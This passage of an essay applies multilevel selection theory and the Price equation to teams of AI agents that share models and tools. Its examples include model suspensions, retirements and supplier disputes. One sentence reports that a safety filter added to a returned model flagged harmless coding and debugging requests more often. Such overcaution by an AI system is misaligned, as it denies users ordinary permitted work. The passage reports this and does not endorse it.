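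In all these systems, a designer decides how team results determine the number of copies each member gets. In nature, without a designer, an organism's offspring add up over all the groups it has lived in. That is closest to scoring by the average, so the climbing game suggests that natural selection can also favour members that do fairly well with any partner and miss a better team whose members do badly apart. Wiegand studied cooperative coevolution using evolutionary game theory, which biologists also apply to natural populations, and concluded that the standard version isn't generally suitable for finding the single best solution.

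Selection in markets often depends on total results too. Suppose one coding model earns $12 million from each of ten products, while a rival earns $60 million from one product and $4 million from each of the other nine. A developer that compares the totals, $120 million and $96 million, will renew the generalist. An engineer who needed only one excellent team would call that a failure, but it may be the right choice for the ten products, because customers want all ten to work.

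If members can choose their partners, selection can also come to resemble best-result scoring without anyone planning it. Suppose every planner in the climbing game can try all three coders and stay with the one it scores highest with. Planner 1 then scores 11 in every round, Planner 2 scores 7 and Planner 3 scores 5, so Planner 1 ranks first even when scores are averaged. A product manager makes this kind of choice when testing several models and keeping the best match. A model that its developer sells to all ten products can't choose among them, and its revenue still depends on how it does in each.

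The training experiments are weaker evidence about markets because they measure team performance, not what people copy. According to *UnityMAS-O*, separate models need more memory and computing power. A specialist reviewer could raise its team's score and still rarely be copied, because every team that wanted one would have to run an extra model that does only one job.

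## Can teams that share members still be selected as whole units?

A company can treat a team as a single entity and score it by how many copies of the whole team people set up, rather than by what happens to its members. This number is the MLS2 count.

Overlap looks harmless in this count. In the teams {a, m} and {m, b}, adding up the members' copies gave 15 instead of 9 because m counted twice. Now suppose the company copies the first team three times and the second once. That makes four new teams, and each is a copy of exactly one old team, so nothing counts twice. We can use the simplest form of the Price equation with teams as the entities. If W is the number of copies a team leaves, Z is its trait and copying is exact, then

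W̄ ΔZ̄ = Cov(W, Z)

Say the first team writes its tests before its code (Z = 1) and the second doesn't (Z = 0). The covariance is 0.5 and mean fitness is 2. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.25, so the share of test-first teams rises by 25 percentage points, from 50% to 75%. This matches the direct count of three out of four teams.

The difficulties start when we ask why one team left more copies than the other, because m affects the results of both.

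### An upgrade for everybody

Suppose three products use the same coding model. The model adds 1 copy to the number each product leaves, and the products' own features add 5, 3 and 1 respectively.

The developer then improves the model. In one scenario, the upgrade adds 6 copies to every product. In another, it adds 1, 4 and 8 copies to the first, second and third products, perhaps because the new model is much better at long jobs, which are most of what the third product handles. The table shows the copies each product leaves and its share of the total.

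| | Before | After an even upgrade | After an uneven upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| First product | 6 (50%) | 12 (40%) | 7 (28%) |
| Second product | 4 (33%) | 10 (33%) | 8 (32%) |
| Third product | 2 (17%) | 8 (27%) | 10 (40%) |

The even upgrade leaves every difference between the products unchanged, so a company that copies only the best product makes the same choice as before. But if all three products leave copies, selection between them gets weaker. The covariance stays the same while mean fitness rises from 4 to 10, so any trait that distinguishes the products changes by only two fifths as much. (An upgrade that doubled every product's copies would have left the shares alone.)

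The uneven upgrade reverses the ranking, although none of the products has changed. The count is still valid, since a wet year can reverse the ranking of two plants in the same way. But a company that now copies the third product is betting that the next version of the model will be good at the same things as the current one.

Shared models can also make a useless trait look useful. Suppose five products run on model M and leave 6 copies each, while five others run on model N and leave 4 each. Four of the M products and one of the N products happen to have a reviewing agent. Products with a reviewer then average 5.6 copies and products without one average 4.4, even though reviewers have no effect. Reviewers will become more common, but only because most of them are in products that run on M. Comparing products on the same model shows that reviewers make no difference, since every M product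 leaves 6 copies and every N product leaves 4, with or without a reviewer.

A price cut can help some products more than others. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces a model that costs a fifth less than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, for both input and output. A product that spends 60% of its revenue on the model would save 12% of its revenue, while one that spends 10% would save 2%.

### The loss of Claude Fable 5

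In June 2026, many teams lost the same member on the same day. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, after learning of a way around the model's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic objected, in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

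The loss of Fable 5 differed from the even upgrade because teams had different replacements, though no team lost the model because of its own results. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, where users could still choose other Claude models. In the coding tool Cursor, the menu still showed Fable 5 while requests went to another model, Composer 2.5, according to a reply to Paul_Harker in *I select Fable in new Agent but get Composer instead*. Cosmic, which sells software for managing web content, moved its customers' agents to Claude Opus 4.8.

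The model's return on 1 July was also uneven. Anthropic restored it first on its own platform and products, and promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as soon as possible. It also added a safety filter, which flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging and sent them to Opus 4.8. The filter would have affected a coding product more than a product that writes advertisements.

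A company that compared its teams' growth that June would have partly measured how good each team's fallback was. Copies of a team can inherit a good fallback, but it helps only when a supplier fails. The suspension could also change a team's membership permanently, even though it lasted less than three weeks. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* explains that the agents Cosmic had moved to Opus 4.8 stayed there unless customers switched them back.

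### Competing for the same member

Teams that share a member can also interfere with each other. Suppose the shared member is a hosted search tool that can handle 120 jobs a day. A company runs two "heavy" teams that each send the tool 30 jobs a day and two "light" teams that each send it 10. It also runs a self-contained team that finishes 20 jobs a day with its own tool. The hosted tool receives 80 jobs a day, well within its capacity, so each heavy team finishes all 30 of its jobs, more than a team of either other design. The company therefore increases the number of heavy teams from two to six.

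The tool now receives 200 jobs a day and can finish only 60% of them. Each heavy team finishes 18 jobs and each light team 6. The self-contained team still finishes 20, which makes it the best of the three designs. The light teams look worse than before, though they haven't changed. A team's fitness here depends on how many copies of it, and of other teams, use the same tool. The first trial couldn't have shown this because the tool had spare capacity then.

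One team's success may also pay for a better component for its rivals. When a coding product attracts customers, the developer of its underlying model earns more and can afford to train a better model, which competing products can then use too.

This gives products a reason to leave improvements to others. Suppose one of ten products reports the model's mistakes to the developer, and the effort leaves it with 1 fewer copy. The resulting fix gives each of the ten an extra half a copy. The reporting product ends up half a copy worse off and the other nine end up half a copy better off, although the ten together gain 4 copies. This is the same problem the helpers had, with products in place of agents. Selection among the ten works against reporting mistakes. Reporting could spread only if products that share one model also competed as a group against products on other models.

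Sometimes the rival is the supplier itself, as with OpenAI, which supplies models to Cursor and sells a competing coding tool, Codex. In August 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also owns the Grok models, bought Cursor. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it intended to end its contract with Cursor and proposed 12 November as the date. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI wrote that it was not confident SpaceX would keep to the terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. Until the contract ended, Cursor would keep the existing models but get no new ones.

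OpenAI didn't mention competition as a reason, but IDC (2026), a market research firm, wrote in September that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex. IDC also suggested that Anthropic might keep supplying Cursor, despite competition from Grok, because it needed SpaceX's computing capacity. Engadget reported in *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown had said the company would keep increasing the compute behind Claude in Cursor.

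OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, then announced a new agreement on 2 December. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now carries the whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra models that OpenAI had planned to withhold. OpenAI says the agreement strengthens protections on how customers can use its models and their outputs. The companies didn't disclose the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how much money influenced the decision.

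The suspension of Fable 5 affected every team that used it, whereas this cutoff would have directly changed the differences between teams by taking models from one product and leaving them with its rivals. The change might have been small, since Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's models at about 5% of user traffic, according to *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) in The Indian Express, and developers could have connected their own OpenAI accounts. But any loss of customers would have been due to Cursor's ownership, because a copy of the same product under another owner would have kept the models.

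### What is good for the shared member

A tool spreads when many teams adopt it, whether or not those teams do well. Suppose 50 teams use a thorough testing tool and each produce 3 new teams, while 50 use a quick one and each produce 2. If each new team keeps its parent's tool, 150 of the 250 new teams have the thorough one, and its share rises from 50% to 60%.

But perhaps each new team chooses its tool afresh, and four out of five pick the quick one because it takes only a minute to install. Then the thorough tool's share falls to 20%, although the teams that used it did better. If a fraction v of new teams keep their parent's tool and the rest choose afresh, the thorough tool ends up with a share of

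0.6v + 0.2(1 − v) = 0.2 + 0.4v

This is above one half only if v is above 0.75, which means that more than three quarters of new teams would have to inherit their tool for the success of its teams to outweigh the convenience of the rival tool.

Biologists distinguish between partners in much the same way. Aphids pass Buchnera bacteria directly to their young, which need the bacteria to survive, so bacteria that harm their aphid also reduce their own chances of being passed on. Lean and Jones point out that most species instead pick up their partners from the environment. They add that a parasite can become so closely bound to its host that it passes from parent to offspring. Because the two then depend on each other, the parasite may evolve into a helpful partner.

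An exclusive relationship can have a similar effect without inheritance. Lean and Jones describe an iris with a tube so long that only one species of fly, with a very long proboscis, can reach its pollen. The proboscis is awkward to use on other flowers, so neither species can easily do without the other. A model that a company has trained for a single product is in a similar position, unlike a general coding model used in ten products.

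This also limits the earlier argument that a group can't succeed in the long run while its members fail. *Independence and the Levels of Selection* (Bourrat, 2024) links that argument to a maximum group size. For example, if no herd can hold more than 100 deer, a type of deer that keeps multiplying must keep forming new herds.

The argument doesn't apply to shared members. When the company made four copies of {a, m} and {m, b}, it had to make three new copies of a and one of b. But if m is a hosted tool, all four new teams can use the original, so the number of teams doubles without any new copies of m. Conversely, a tool might enter a thousand new teams in the same year that most of its existing teams shut down.

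The supplier may also retire a model that some teams depend on. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December. OpenAI generally retires models that are two generations old to free up computing power for newer ones. A team that does better with GPT-5.6 than with any other model will still lose it. So the shared member has its own fitness, which depends on how it compares with other models, and no single team's success determines it.

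### Hosts and their microbes

Animals and plants live with large communities of microbes. Some biologists treat a host and its microbes as one individual, called a holobiont, and argue that natural selection can act on it as a unit. A microbe that helps its host digest food would then be part of the holobiont much as a liver is part of an animal.

The main objection is that most holobionts don't reproduce as wholes. A calf gets its genes from its parents but can pick up many of its microbes from the ground, its food and other animals. Parents with very successful microbes may therefore have a calf with quite different ones. Without a reliable resemblance between parent and offspring, the effects of selection among holobionts can't accumulate over generations. Lean and Jones agree, and say that defenders of the holobiont assume an MLS2 count without showing that these communities leave offspring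 communities.

Some communities are intermediate cases that inherit only part of their membership. One kind of beetle burrows into trees and carries a fungus that keeps the tree from sealing the burrow with sap. Wilson and Sober called the beetle and the organisms it carries a "multi-species superorganism". Young beetles get some of these organisms from their parents and some from their surroundings.

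Lean and Jones prefer to explain cooperation between species with MLS1, which doesn't require communities to reproduce. Insects that take a flower's help and give nothing back may outcompete helpful ones within a meadow, as non-helpers did within each team, but more flowers and insects spread from meadows with few such cheaters. Each species still evolves separately, with the meadow as part of its environment.

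Microbes from the surroundings resemble a tool that each team installs for itself, because each host has its own microbial cells. Soil fungi are closer to a hosted tool. Many trees give fungi sugar in exchange for water and minerals, and a single fungus can be attached to the roots of several trees. If one tree dies, the fungus can live on the others. A tree that feeds the fungus well may also help supply a neighbour that competes with that tree for light, though ecologists disagree about how much trees gain from one another in this way. We can count each tree's seedlings without counting any of them twice, but the seeds don't carry the fungus.

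People can copy an AI team whole, unlike a wild community. Biologists have done something similar in the laboratory by growing many communities of microbes, discarding those that score poorly on some measure, and starting new communities from samples of the rest. Lean and Jones describe such experiments as creating MLS2 artificially, since the researchers supply the reproduction that nature usually doesn't. A firm that copies its best team of planner, coder and tester is doing the same. So the objection to holobionts applies less to AI teams whose members are all copied together than to teams whose copies contain only a list of outside services, which may no longer be available.

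### Songs and singers

W. Ford Doolittle and Austin Booth proposed another answer in their 2017 paper "It's the song, not the singer". They accept that a host's microbes don't stay together from one generation to the next, but they think a pattern of activity recurs. For example, one microbe breaks down plant fibre, a second lives on what the first leaves over, and a third uses the second's waste. Different species can fill these roles in different animals, so the pattern (the song) stays much the same even when the species (the singers) change. Doolittle and Booth argue that selection can favour the pattern itself.

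A metabolic process carried out by several species can last because it creates openings for new microbes to take part. As long as the first step leaves by-products, any microbe that can live on them benefits from joining, and species can evolve to fill that role better. Processes that reliably attract microbes to carry them out will last longer and occur in more places than those that don't.

Lean and Jones call this view controversial. Their objection to holobionts also applies here, because the song in one cow's gut needn't come from the song in any particular other gut. An MLS2 account requires us to count the song's offspring, which we can't do, although we can count the places where it occurs or measure how long it has lasted. Doolittle himself, in later work with Andrew Inkpen, distinguished "re-production", in which something merely comes into being again, from reproduction with a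 parent and a child.

A team's design is a better candidate for selection as a whole unit, because a firm that copies the team's roles, instructions and order of work can record which team the design came from. Two designs can also remain distinct while using the same model. However, a fault in that model can still harm both teams, and they can still compete for its capacity.

Developers replace models often enough to test the idea that a team design can persist while its members change. At the end of July 2026, GitHub (2026) gave a month's notice that it would remove six models from Copilot, with a few exceptions for subscribers on annual plans. It suggested replacing Opus 4.5 and 4.6 with Claude Opus 5 or one of two earlier versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.6 Flash. A team design that lasts two years may outlast every model it started with.

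A model on a team can sometimes be replaced without anyone on the team doing anything. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) explains that requests to most retired models fail, but that Google planned to send requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones from 1 December. A customer's program would keep running, but with different answers, speeds and costs.

That a design keeps running doesn't mean that it keeps its advantage. To test this, a company could run several designs with the old model and its possible replacements before the old one disappears. These invented results show two ways it could turn out:

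| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Design B | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Design C | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Design D | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 |

Design A beats Design B by 2 points with every model. If the developer replaces model X with model Z, a company that had copied A still has the better design, so it makes sense to say that selection favoured the design.

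C beats D with model X but loses to it with Y and Z. A company that compared them while using X would have copied C, and C's score would fall from 8 to 4 when Z replaced X. Selection would have favoured the combination of C and X, which the company can't keep when the developer retires X.

There is little public evidence about which pattern is more common. Cosmic says its customers' agents kept running without interruption when it moved them from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, but this is a company's description of its own product and doesn't show whether the agents worked as well as before. By contrast, TechRadar quotes a user who called GPT-5.6 Sol the only model usable for cybersecurity research. This complaint isn't a measurement, but it would be surprising if every design transferred smoothly.

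I suspect designs that mostly divide up and check work will transfer better than designs full of instructions for correcting one model's particular faults.

### Teams with several parents

A team's design can also come from several earlier teams or from none. A company might take its planning instructions from one team and its testing routine from another, or build a team from scratch. The ordinary Price equation usually assumes that each descendant has one ancestor, so an ancestor's fitness is its number of descendants.

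In 2009, Kerr and Godfrey-Smith published a generalized version that allows any pattern of links. An ancestor can be linked to any number of descendants, and a descendant can be linked to several ancestors or to none. Let zᵢ be the trait of old team i and z′ⱼ the trait of new team j. Let aᵢ be the number of links that lead from old team i, and dⱼ the number that lead to new team j. In slightly simplified notation, the equation is

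Δz̄ = Cov(a, z)/ā − Cov(d, z′)/d̄ + E(z′ − z)

where E is the average over all links of the difference between the new team's trait and the old team's.

The term with a describes selection. It is positive if teams with more of the trait have more links to the next generation. E(z′ − z) describes change along the links, such as when somebody alters a design while copying it. The term with d corrects for new teams having different numbers of parents. Without it, a team with three parents would count three times because it appears in three links, and a team with no parents would not count at all. If every new team has exactly one parent, this term is zero and the equation reduces to the ordinary one.

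We can derive the equation by averaging over links. If we average the old teams' traits over all links, each team counts once per link, so the result is z̄ + Cov(a, z)/ā. The same average for the new teams is z̄′ + Cov(d, z′)/d̄. The second average minus the first is E(z′ − z), and rearranging gives the equation.

Suppose a company has three old teams, P, Q and R, and only P writes its tests first. The company copies P directly, combines parts of P and Q into a second new team, and builds a third from scratch. R leaves no descendants. The first two new teams write their tests first and the third doesn't, so the share of test-first teams rises from one third to two thirds.

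Two of the three links come from P and one comes from Q. The selection term is +1/3, because P has the trait and the most links. Change along the links is also +1/3, because the combined team has the trait but one of its parents, Q, does not. These terms add up to +2/3, but that sum counts the combined team twice and leaves out the team made from scratch. A correction of −1/3 gives the right total of +1/3.

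The company could also use fractional links, such as half a link from P and half from Q to the combined team. The same algebra works, and the correction disappears if each new team's links add up to one. These weights divide a team's ancestry among its parents, unlike the membership weights, which divided a member among its teams.

The links are an input to the equation, and a shared model makes it harder to decide where to draw them. Suppose ten old products and ten new ones all use the same coding model. If using the same model counts as a link, every old product has ten links, one to each new product. The selection term is then zero whatever the products' traits are, so in the equation the whole change in the average trait comes from differences between linked products. If a link instead means that somebody copied an old product's design, one old product might have nine links, another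 might have one, and the other eight might have none. The selection term can then be large, even though the products and the change in their average trait are the same.
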